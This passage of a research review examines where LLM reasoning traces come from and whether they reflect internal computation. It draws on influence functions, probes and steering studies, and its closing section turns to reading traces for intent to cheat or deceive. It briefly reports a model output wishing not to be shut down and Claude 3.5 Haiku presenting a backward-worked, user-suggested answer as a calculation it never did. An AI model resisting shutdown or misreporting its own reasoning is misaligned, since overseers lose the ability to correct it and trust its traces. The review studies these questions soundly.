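In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) examined whether the self-checking in long traces already existed on the web. They first used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to find pages that verify an answer or solve a problem in several ways. One was a lesson in which a student answers x = 2 to x + 7 = 10, substitutes 2 into the equation, gets 9 and sees that she has to start again. Another described a game of solving 78 − 57 by as many methods as possible.

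For a broader search, they had GPT-4o write 31 phrases typical of "aha" moments, such as "Wait, actually...", "Am I missing something?" and "Let's verify by working backward." They searched for these in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages often used in pretraining. They used MinHash, which finds similar passages quickly by comparing short numerical fingerprints of the texts.

Many of the matches came from discussion forums. In a Stack Exchange thread about a biased coin, one user posts a calculation and asks "Is this correct?" Another replies that two probabilities look swapped but the approach is good, and the first writes "oh i see now!" With the names removed, the exchange would look much like a trace. Yeo and colleagues suggest that long traces may have originated in human dialogue. That would fit Kim and colleagues' observation that reasoning models often write as if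 several people were arguing.

The search is weak evidence for that origin. Yeo and colleagues give examples of the matches but no counts, and they note that many OpenWebMath pages come from forums anyway. The same phrase can also have different uses. A forum poster who ends a reply with "Does that make sense?" is asking whether the reader has understood, whereas in a trace the phrase may introduce a check of the writer's own work. Above all, finding a phrase in a corpus doesn't show that a model learned anything from the page.

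Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the phrases matter little for accuracy. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 52.0% to 77.4%, but "wait", "alternatively" and "recheck" did not become noticeably more frequent. Kou and colleagues' history of "wait" in OLMo-3 suggests that newer models may also have learned such words directly from other models' traces.

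### Estimating the influence of a document

To find out exactly what a document contributed to a model, a researcher would have to remove it from the corpus, train the model again and compare the two versions. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining:

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, and f is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of an output. The loss L(x, θ) measures how badly the model predicts document x. Training on x pushes the parameters in the direction −∇L. The matrix H describes the curvature of the overall training loss, which determines how far they would move. The gradient ∇f converts that movement into a change in the output's log-probability. A positive score means that giving x more weight in training would have made the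 output more likely.

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes scaling this method up to a model with 52 billion parameters. One of the outputs studied expressed a wish not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared strings of words with the output, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, they were about survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs. These English passages also influenced Korean and Turkish translations of the output, more strongly in larger models, so shared wording can't be the whole explanation. Text that reads like a wish can evidently come from what people have written about machines, but this doesn't settle whether it also reflects an aim of the model.

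A trace for a mathematics word problem showed a similar contrast. The top passage for the small model shared only the word "clip" with the problem, while the top passage for the large model explained the reasoning for a similar problem. That passage was both explanatory in style and relevant in content, so the example is consistent with both the register account and the content account.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) gives more informative results because it compares many questions. The researchers used two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of five million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens). Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved doing two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through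 two points, or solving a linear equation. For each question, the researchers ranked the documents by their influence on everything the model wrote, including the trace.

The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, it appeared there only twice with the smaller model, each time spread over separate documents, and never with the larger. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, though, documents in the sample but outside the top 500 contained answers to individual steps.

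Many of the influential documents contained a procedure instead. For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger, the top 100 documents included at least one that gave the method as code or a formula. One was a JavaScript function that calculates (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁). Stack Exchange pages were about ten times as common near the top of the rankings as expected by chance.

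A document's influence on one slope question was a good predictor of its influence on another, but not of its influence on a different kind of reasoning question. This is some evidence against the register account. If the models drew mainly on a general habit of explanation, we would expect the same documents to help with every task, since all the traces are written in much the same "First, let's..." style. Questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly showed no such correlation. Ruis and colleagues found that the formatting of steps accounted for some of the correlation, but they attribute most of it to the procedure.

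The study sampled only part of the pretraining data, so it may have missed rarer and more influential documents. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain their results, given how relevant the top documents were. The scores measure what made the model likely to write its trace, not how the trace affected the answer. To keep the calculation manageable, it covers only the small networks inside each layer and holds attention fixed. A model reads its earlier steps through attention, so the scores can't identify the documents from which it learned to use those steps.

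### Checking influence by unlearning

Because scores for single documents are noisy, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues averaged them over groups in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026). They sorted 5.68 million documents from the corpus of OLMo-3, a model with published training data, by 24 topics and 24 formats. A format, such as documentation, question-and-answer forum or customer support, is close to a register. They estimated how each of the 576 combinations influenced performance on four multiple-choice tests.

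Documentation had the most positive influence on tests of science and academic knowledge. Scores on SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, benefited from customer support text, FAQs and forums. Its pattern of influence across the 576 groups had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.22 with those of the other three tests, which correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. So the most useful kind of text depended on the task, and tutorial-like explanation was not always the best.

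The researchers tested whether the influential documents mattered by using unlearning, further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen text. They made one copy of the model unlearn the most influential documents on a topic and another unlearn random documents on the same topic. The table shows how much more accuracy the first copy lost, as a median over 72 such pairs.

| Test | Extra loss, percentage points | 95% interval |
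|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge (science exam questions) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores passed this check for social reasoning but failed it for ARC-Challenge, the study's test of scientific reasoning, where unlearning random documents did slightly more harm. That failure is a reason for caution about influence scores in general. Ruis and colleagues' own check was more encouraging. When they removed influential documents from fine-tuning data and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

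Even a perfect score on the unlearning check would not show where traces come from, because the models chose among fixed answers instead of writing their own. The 576 groups also lacked the documents most likely to contain worked solutions. According to the study's earlier version, *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026), the sorting covered about 87% of the documents and left out the corpus's separate collections of mathematics, code, arXiv papers and Wikipedia pages.

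### Training on selected registers

Changing the training text gives more direct evidence of its effect than an influence score does. Myntti and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters, each on up to 100 billion tokens of web text from a single register. Instructions and descriptions gave the best average scores on nine standard tests, followed closely by opinion pieces. Discussion forums, transcribed speech and news gave noticeably worse scores, and song lyrics, machine translations and advertising gave the worst.

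No register was best at everything. The model trained on instructions did well on questions about handling physical objects but was among the worst on MMLU. Encyclopedia-like text produced the best scores on MMLU and science questions. Narrative helped with questions about social situations but left the model barely above guessing on the harder science questions. A mixture of instructions, descriptions and opinion beat the unfiltered web text and each register on its own. Adding forum discussions to a similar mixture lowered the average score.

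The tests didn't require written reasoning, so that last result doesn't rule out the idea that forums taught models to reason. Forum threads could teach a model to check its work without raising its score on a multiple-choice test that it answers immediately. The models were also small, and registers differ in subject matter as well as form. Instructions often mention tools and ingredients, for example, which may explain why they helped with questions about physical objects.

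Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, came closer to how a reasoning model is trained. They pretrained four models with eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One was trained only on a general corpus of web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, questions with worked answers made up 20% of the text. One model's questions came from a large, varied collection, another's from a smaller set of long, carefully chosen traces, and the third's from both. The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on the long traces. The first column of scores is for mathematics only, and the second averages harder tests of mathematics, science, programming and following instructions.

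| Pretraining text | Mathematics before fine-tuning, % | Average after fine-tuning, % |
|---|---|---|
| General corpus only | 47.2 | 29.9 |
| With long traces | 52.6 | 37.3 |
| With varied questions and answers | 75.6 | 46.7 |
| With both | 72.4 | 51.0 |

Giving the first model twice as much fine-tuning data raised its score only to 34.0%. After reinforcement learning, it solved 12.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 45.2% for the model pretrained on both collections. Akter and colleagues conclude that later training can't make up for a pretraining corpus without reasoning data. The comparison is not quite even, because the doubled fine-tuning set may have contained much less data than the 200 billion tokens of reasoning data used in pretraining (20% of a trillion).

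The order of the rows is more relevant to the dispute about register. Before fine-tuning, the varied collection helped far more than the long traces, even though the long traces contained more explicit reasoning. Variety of problems apparently mattered more than the amount of careful explanation per problem. But both collections consist of worked answers, which teach mathematics and the form of explanation together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from each.

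### Abstract data with no explanations

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) briefly trained models on sequences generated by simple programs before training them on ordinary text. Some tasks were to sort a list, reverse it, or delete duplicates, so that 7 3 7 9 becomes 7 3 9. Others involved balanced brackets or the contents of a stack after a series of additions and removals. The sequences contained no explanations, words or facts about the world.

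About two million tokens of this material, equal to between 0.1% and 0.3% of the ordinary text that followed, were enough to improve models trained on web pages, program code or mathematics problems. A model with the abstract stage needed only 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to predict that kind of text as well as a model trained on all of it without the abstract stage. The benefit persisted in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. On a set of short programming problems, a model of 124 million parameters found some solutions after the abstract stage, while the same model without it found none in up to 80 attempts per problem.

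In tests on small models, the benefit depended on the structure of the sequences, and shuffling the tokens within each sequence eliminated it. In one test, the model had to find the value with a particular label among 30 labelled values. Training on balanced brackets raised accuracy from about 10% to 98%. In a similar case, training on deleting duplicates helped mainly through the attention layers. Copying only those layers into a new model gave 88.9% accuracy, while copying the whole model gave 18.9%.

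Looking up a labelled value is much like finding "36" in an earlier line of the pen problem. The ability to read back a written result, which the content account requires, can therefore develop without any explanatory text. But Jiang and colleagues mainly report how well models predict text and perform on tests, not how much a trace helps them. They also later trained their larger models on ordinary web pages, which include many explanations.

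### Letter puzzles outside the training data

An experimenter who trains a model on an artificial corpus knows everything the model has seen. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used such a corpus to test whether traces work beyond the training data. The models learned two operations on strings of letters. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the trace is the string the first one produces.

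The models got both the trace and the answer right every time on combinations of operations they had seen in training. They got both right in 0.01% of cases when familiar operations were combined in a new way, and in none when an operation was absent from training. The table lists results for the trace and the answer separately.

| Training combinations | Test combination | Correct trace, % | Correct answer, % |
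|---|---|---|---|
| All except shift, shift | Shift, shift | 100 | 0.01 |
| All except rotate, rotate | Rotate, rotate | 100 | 0.01 |
| Rotate, shift | Shift, rotate | 0 | 100 |
| Shift, rotate | Rotate, shift | 0 | 100 |

Rotating APPLE twice gives APPLE again, because each rotation moves every letter 13 places in a 26-letter alphabet. A model that had never seen this combination wrote the correct intermediate string, NCCYR, but then applied a shift instead of the second rotation, as in a combination it had seen, which gives CCYRN. In the last two rows, the models again followed the familiar procedure, but the order of the steps doesn't affect the answer. APPLE becomes CCYRN whether it is rotated first, with NCCYR as the intermediate string, or shifted first, with PPLEA.

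Zhao and colleagues also changed the length of the strings, the number of steps and the format of the question. They report the same general pattern, in which traces work on problems close to the training data and fail under even moderate changes. They conclude that the reasoning is a "brittle mirage" produced by matching patterns. A theorem supports their view that the distance from the training data sets the limit:

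R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

R_test is the expected loss on new problems, and R_train is the average loss on n training examples. B is the largest possible loss, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Δ measures how far the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. The bound is an upper limit on test loss, so it can't prove that a model will fail. When the test combinations never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, which is higher than any possible loss, so it rules nothing out. The theorem also applies to any model that learns from examples, with or without traces.

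The narrow training in these experiments is a bigger problem than the size of the models. Some were tiny, but those trained from scratch ranged from 62,000 to three billion parameters, and the researchers also fine-tuned existing models with 8 and 14 billion. When an operation is absent from training and nothing in the question explains it, no reasoner could apply it, so a score of zero is weak evidence that a model can't reason. New combinations of known operations are a fairer test, but the training data for that test were ambiguous. In the second row of the table, every training example that began with a rotation continued with a shift. These examples fit both "carry out the second operation" and "after a rotation, shift", and the models learned the second rule.

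When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data that included the new combinations, it generally learned them quickly from a share of only about 0.015%. A model pretrained on the web has seen far more combinations of far more operations, so it should be less likely to rely on such shortcuts, though it may still use some for rare kinds of problem.

Zhao and colleagues describe the cases with a wrong trace and a right answer as unfaithful, but these traces may be faithful in the sense used elsewhere. A model that writes NCCYR and then CCYRN has probably shifted the first string to get the second. If so, the trace accurately shows how the model reached its answer, even though the question required a different procedure.

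### From origin to use

A language model learns its phrases from text, so we should expect its explanations to resemble the ones people write. We can't tell from that resemblance how the trace contributes to an answer. A model that learned to add from school websites takes its wording from those pages, but it still uses each carry it writes to compute the sum. It may also have learned from the same pages to finish with "Let's check our answer" even when no check follows, in which case the phrase doesn't contribute to the answer. We can distinguish these cases only by experimenting on the trace itself, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did when they edited chains of invented names.

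Knowing where a trace comes from helps test one rival explanation, that the model is reciting a memorised solution. If it is, the trace adds little, however convincing it looks. Ruis and colleagues found evidence against this explanation for simple arithmetic and algebra, but they add that models can still recite when a test question has appeared often enough in training. Origins can also help predict where traces will fail. A model that has seen many explanations of a subject but few procedures may write fluent steps that don't solve the problem.

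### Taking the explanations out

The register account makes a prediction about pretraining. A model that has never read explanatory text should gain little from writing a trace, because there is no such kind of document for the trace to evoke. To test this, a researcher could train one model on a full corpus and another on a corpus of the same size without explanatory text, and compare

(accuracy with a trace − accuracy without)_full − (accuracy with a trace − accuracy without)_filtered

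The pretraining studies by Myntti, Akter and Jiang and their colleagues mainly report total scores, from which this difference can't be calculated. Akter and colleagues' first model is the closest to a filtered one because it wasn't trained on any collection of worked answers, but its general corpus still contained mathematical web pages and code.

Traces helped Prystawski and colleagues' network models and Valmeekam and colleagues' small maze models, even though both were trained on small artificial corpora with no explanatory prose. These results do not show how much of the gain from traces in a web-trained model depends on explanations in its training data.

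Explanatory pages would be hard to filter out of a web corpus fairly, because they also contain much of the mathematics a model learns. A model trained on the filtered corpus might gain less from a trace only because it could no longer multiply reliably. A better control would keep every worked solution but rewrite it in another style, such as bare equations, code or casual notes, so the model still saw all the steps.

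Unlearning would take less compute than training two models from scratch. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) proposed making a model unlearn one training dataset at a time to measure what each contributed, and named chain-of-thought reasoning as an ability whose source the method might reveal. Matlin and colleagues' mixed results suggest that such a test would need random controls from the same subject. Researchers would also have to measure the gain before any fine-tuning on traces, because other models' traces would reintroduce the explanatory text.

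## Comparing the trace with activity inside the model

If the latent account is right, a probe should often find the answer to the pen problem, 29, in a model's activations before the model writes it. In 2026, several groups looked for such early answers and compared their timing with the text. The results vary widely with the kind of question. An early answer is also easy to overinterpret, because a model may have an answer available without having settled on it, or may settle on one and still use the rest of the trace to check it.

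### Three ways to find when an answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three methods to predict a model's final answer from the opening part of its reasoning trace, and compared how early each method succeeded. They tested two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion), on questions with four answer options.

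A probe reads the answer from the activations. Ordinary probes look at one position in the text, and on R1's traces that gave an average accuracy of only 32%. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an attention probe, which combines all the positions so far. For each option c it computes a score

z_c = Σ_t a_t (v_c · h_t)

where h_t is the hidden state at position t in one layer and v_c is a learned direction for option c. The weights a_t add up to 1 and are larger at positions that the probe has learned to treat as informative. This probe averaged 88%. A more powerful probe might partly solve the questions itself, though. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it reached only 28%. That control proves little, because a probe trained on random labels would fail either way.

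Forced answering needs no training. The researchers cut off the trace, add the end-of-reasoning marker and the start of an answer, and read the probability the model assigns to each of the four answer letters.

The third method uses only the text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same partial trace and predicted which option the model would choose. It was instructed not to solve the question itself, and to make no prediction if the text didn't yet favour an option.

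### Easy and hard questions

The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and from GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, and the text-only reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved at similar rates.

Boppana and colleagues call a trace performative when it continues to look like deliberation although the activations already give the answer away. To measure this, they compared how fast accuracy rises over the trace:

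performativity = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of reader accuracy|

They also calculated it with forced answers in place of the probe.

| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

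Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 90% to 100% over a trace while the reader's rises from 50% to 100%. The slopes are 0.1 and 0.5, so the measure, which is the difference between them, is 0.4. A value near zero means that both accuracies improve at about the same rate as the text grows. The measure misses constant gaps, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead throughout would also score zero. It also depends on how cautious the reader is, since a less cautious reader would have guessed sooner. But R1's accuracy curves show the same contrast between the two sets of questions.

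GPT-OSS falls in between on GPQA-Diamond. Its probe was trained only on MMLU-Redux and averaged just 51% there. But the forced answers gave a similar value, so a weak probe can't fully explain this result.

One MMLU-Redux question was about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe had over 90% confidence in R1's eventual answer from the first step, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. With smaller models, the probe was less able to predict the answer early in the trace. For a distilled R1 model of 1.5 billion parameters, it began near chance on MMLU-Redux and improved mainly in the second half of the trace. Whether a question is easy enough for a model to keep deliberating after the probe can predict its answer therefore depends on the model.

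### Backtracking

R1 and GPT-OSS reconsidered less often when their answer seemed settled from the start. If they wrote "wait" and reconsidered just as often in those cases, the habit would look like imitation. Boppana and colleagues found that in 215 of R1's 522 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below 90%. Steps where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation made up 2.0% of steps in these traces and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

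Backtracking is about twice as common when the model's internal answer is less certain. According to the paper's abstract, it occurs "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts, but these rates don't support that claim.

The link is weaker within a single trace. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large change in the probe's confidence as in other stretches. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the pattern changed with a different window. In some traces, the text and the probe do match closely. One question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, and the probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the trace mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to the correct option.

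### Commitment step by step

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* tests nine open models on seven sets of questions using a simpler method, the logit lens. This method applies the model's output layer to hidden states partway through the network to show which token would be most likely if the computation stopped there. The researchers counted a model as committed when the correct answer's probability exceeded 0.3, and counted the answer as written once it had appeared in the trace. The two measures matched on 61.9% of steps on average. The rate ranged from 91.6% for a seven-billion-parameter distilled R1 model on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a test of planning.

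The researchers classified 58.0% of the mismatches as "confabulated" steps, which they interpret as text written after the answer has settled. But they define these as mismatched steps at which the internal probability barely moves, so it is unsurprising that the answer never changes during them. Also, 85% of them lacked the paper's own sign of early commitment, an internal answer at least two steps ahead of the text. In some, the right answer may have appeared in the text, perhaps in a list of options, while its probability was still low.

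An intervention gives better evidence. Cutting a trace at one of these steps left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting the same trace at a random step. We would expect this difference if the steps don't contribute to the answer, but also if they tend to come late in the trace, when most of the work is done.

The study also appears to contradict Boppana and colleagues, who found that the text and the model's internal activity moved together on harder questions. In this study, traces tended to improve accuracy more where the timing of the two agreed less (r = −0.42). However, the correlation depends heavily on ProsQA, and a rank-based version was not statistically significant.

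*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* uses forced answers after every sentence. If p_i is the model's confidence in its forced answer after i sentences, the commitment boundary is the sentence where confidence rises most:

i* = the i that maximises p_i − p_{i−1}

In GPT-OSS-20B's traces for competition mathematics, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the second-largest rise. Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. The researchers found that the boundary's position depended more on the model family than on task difficulty.

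The study excluded problems that the model solved without a trace, so the text before the boundary did contribute to these answers. Before the boundary, some traces contained confident guesses that the model later dropped, and these traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. The content account also predicts a sudden rise at one sentence if that sentence supplies a result the model was missing.

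### Answers readable before the trace begins

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer even earlier. They tested five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no tasks and read the activations at the colon after "Let's think step by step". Their probe is the difference between the average activations before a "yes" and before a "no":

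w = μ_yes − μ_no

They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing would score 0.5. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Task | AUC before the trace | Accuracy gained by writing a trace, points |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 0.910 | 9.4 |
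| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 |

The answer was hardest to predict in advance on logical deduction, where the trace helped most. But on sport, the answer was predictable early and the trace was still useful, presumably because it corrected some early answers. The pattern also does not hold across models. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from a trace on logical deduction, 24 points, yet its answers there were the easiest to predict in advance.

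To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activations at every later token. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, another version of the paper, reports that this flipped over 50% of answers. Random directions of the same size flipped fewer, though strong steering in any direction reduced the models to guessing. Some steered models invented facts to support the new answer, for example that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

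These errors resemble rationalisation, but the steering continued while the model wrote its answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the steering may have influenced the answer directly without changing any earlier decision. The steering direction may also represent a general idea such as "implausible" rather than a chosen answer.

In the only reasoning model tested in one study, researchers could sometimes read the answer in advance but could rarely change it by steering. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with decisions about whether to call an external tool. A probe could predict these decisions in reasoning models, sometimes before the first reasoning token. Steering changed between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and test, and the trace often justified the new decision.

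*MicroLens* (2026), which describes a viewer for activations, shows a single case of an early answer to a question that takes two lookups. The question was about the country where a celebrity was born. At the question mark, Gemma-3-4B's top-ranked word was "Canberra" from layer 25 of 34 onward. The model wrote the country's name, "Australia", only later, in its reasoning.

### Answers computed while the model writes

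Arithmetic with several dependent steps gives the opposite result. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, and asked for A. They trained a separate probe for each variable, position and layer, and made sure no sum appeared in both the training and test problems.

Before Qwen2.5-7B began its trace, the best probes found C in 50.6% of cases, B in 22.6% and A in 18.1%. While it wrote the trace, probe accuracy reached 100% for all three, in the order the calculation uses them. Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on a two-step problem. When a problem included a variable that the answer didn't require, probes never read its value with comparable accuracy.

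Kudo and colleagues then copied activations from one problem into another. Copying activations from the trace often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, while copying them from the question had little effect. The influence also followed the written steps, with the result "B = 5" depending on the line just before it and the next line that used B depending on "B = 5".

They conclude that the traces faithfully reflect the computation. They suggest that Cox and colleagues got different results because most tasks in that study need only factual or common-sense knowledge, and they point out that the results for logical deduction, the exception, agree with their own. But their test favours this conclusion, because the prompt showed the models exactly which steps to write and the researchers supplied the written steps when they patched activations. The trace may not reflect the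 computation when a model chooses its own steps for a familiar kind of question.

### Calculating, bluffing and working backwards

Probes show that a value is present but not how the model got it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with circuit tracing, which breaks activations into interpretable features and maps how they influence each other and the next token. Their post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes three kinds of case.

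When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step that Claude wrote down. For a problem that required the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had calculated the cosine, but they found no sign of a calculation. In another version, the problem multiplied such a cosine by five, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. Claude worked backwards to a cosine of 0.8, because 5 × 0.8 = 4, and presented 0.8 as a result it had calculated.

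The text looked much the same each time, so its style reveals little about which process produced it. The false calculations appeared on a problem too hard for the model to solve internally, which complicates the idea that harder questions lead to more faithful traces. A hard problem makes written steps useful only if the model can carry out each step. These are a few selected examples from one model. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) also notes that the method analyses single forward passes, so it doesn't follow an answer through a long trace.

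### Does a readable answer mean a settled one?

An answer that a probe can predict may still change during the trace. On the Python question, the probe was 90% confident in an answer that R1 then changed. Cox and colleagues' anachronism task gives stronger evidence. Their probes predicted the answer almost perfectly before the trace, and replacing the trace with dots usually left the answer unchanged, but a trace with a planted mistake changed it more than half the time in every model.

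A probe may also pick up the word that the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes for the next candidate a model would name and for its final answer. They used logic puzzles with several candidates and read the activations just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong one. The next-candidate probe was right 96.6% of the time and the final-answer probe 22.1%, little better than the 18.6% expected from guessing. The final-answer probe was still at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, and reached 85.7% one token before.

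On MMLU questions, though, Han and colleagues found the reverse. Using an attention probe like Boppana and colleagues', they could read Qwen3-8B's final answer much more easily than the next option the trace would mention, even before it had mentioned any. When the model was going to answer wrongly, the probe predicted its wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. A probe that was solving the questions itself would have predicted the correct answer more often, so the random-label problem is less worrying than it first appeared. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the probe together, so they can't tell which change reversed the result.

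Other decisions become readable in the activations only at the end of the trace. *Why2Speak*, a 2026 study of models that can act or abstain, found that activations over the first three quarters of the trace predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68, no better than the input text alone. The AUC rose to 0.976 at the end, but a probe there may simply be detecting what the model has just written.

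Dalton found a similar gap in addition problems. He could decode the carries with probes at many points in the trace, but when he asked the model directly for its answer, its responses usually became reliably correct only near the end. Forced answers therefore usefully supplement probes, but they show what a model would answer if it had to stop at that point, and it might change its answer if allowed to continue.

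### Does a settled answer make the rest imitation?

After reaching 29 in the pen problem, a model might write "29 + 7 = 36, which is 3 × 12". This check is useful only when the answer is wrong. If the answer is right, neither the check nor a filler sentence would change the answer's probability, so a method that looks for changes in probability can't distinguish between them.

Another problem with the commitment boundary is that researchers find it in hindsight. When a check overturns an answer, the largest rise in confidence will often come at or after the check, so the check counts as reasoning before the boundary. Only checks that confirmed an answer remain after it.

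*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* also tested the later text by corrupting numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces for AIME problems. With a fifth of the numbers changed, the answer stayed the same in 95% of cases when the changes came after the boundary and in 61% when they came before it. This comparison may understate the later text's importance, because the model still had the intact opening when the later numbers were changed. With half of the later numbers changed, 28% of the answers changed, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that these steps have "little to no impact". The researchers caution that later steps may serve other purposes, such as adjusting the model's confidence or supporting follow-up questions.

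Stopping the trace early is a more practical test. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 on MMLU-Redux once the probe's confidence reached 95%. This cut token use by 80% and kept 97% of the accuracy, so most of the remaining text was unnecessary for the answer. In the boundary study, a probe trained on mathematics cut token use on logic puzzles by only 6%, and accuracy still fell from 97% to 86%. Some of that loss may have occurred because the probe triggered too soon, but high probe confidence is still a poor guarantee that nothing useful remains in the trace.

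Even when text in a trace is idle, it doesn't support the register account of why traces raise accuracy, because text written after a model already has the right answer can't have led the model to it. The clearest performative traces come from MMLU-type questions, where Sprague and colleagues had found that traces add little to accuracy. These traces are good evidence that models write explanations out of habit, but not that explanatory style produces correct answers.

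### Wang's case for latent reasoning

Wang uses evidence of early answers to argue that researchers should, by default, study reasoning in the hidden states and treat the trace as a partial view of it. He compares three hypotheses, which assign the main role to the hidden states, to the meaning of the written trace, or to extra serial computation in any form. His case for hidden states has three parts:

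- Written traces are often incomplete or unfaithful.
- Hidden states sometimes contain intermediate results, or signs of whether an answer is correct, before the text does.
- Changing hidden states can improve reasoning without a written trace, as in He and colleagues' steering experiments.

He accepts that most of the studies he cites change several things at once. To separate the hypotheses, he proposes comparing a baseline with five conditions: a change to the meaning of the trace, a change to the hidden states, a matched control for each, and extra computation alone. In his own experiments, the hypothesis with the most support varied by task. Methods that work on hidden states led by 1.9 points on school word problems, and methods based on written text led by 2.3 points on questions that require looking up several documents. Extra computation led by 3.4 points on competition mathematics,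 and no approach clearly led on programming.

On the word problems, destroying the relevant hidden state while keeping the text did 4.9 points more harm than corrupting the text while keeping the hidden state. On the document questions, corrupting the text did more harm, by 1.9 points. But Wang had designed that task to require a written search plan, so the trace was bound to matter there.

The title, *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, is stronger than this evidence justifies. Latent reasoning and the chain of thought are also hard to separate, because a model can use written words only through its hidden states. If it reads "36" in its trace and then subtracts 7, the 36 is in both the trace and the hidden states. Changing the hidden states could therefore change the answer even if the trace were essential. In Kudo and colleagues' patching experiments, for example, the activations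 that controlled the answer were those at the written steps.

Wang says his default view would weaken if experiments with equal amounts of computation repeatedly found that changing the text affects answers more than a matched change to the hidden states, or that extra computation alone accounts for the gains. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment with lookup chains comes close to the first result, since editing a written name changed the answer more often than patching its activations did. But the patch was probably the weaker intervention, so this is only weak evidence against Wang.

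## What a trace can show about intent

People who oversee AI systems read traces for signs that a model plans to cheat, deceive or cause harm. Such aims are harder to check than answers, because nobody has a list of a model's aims to compare with its trace. Probes can show when a model has an answer ready, since anyone can work out that 29 pens are good and look for 29 in the activations.

### A working definition

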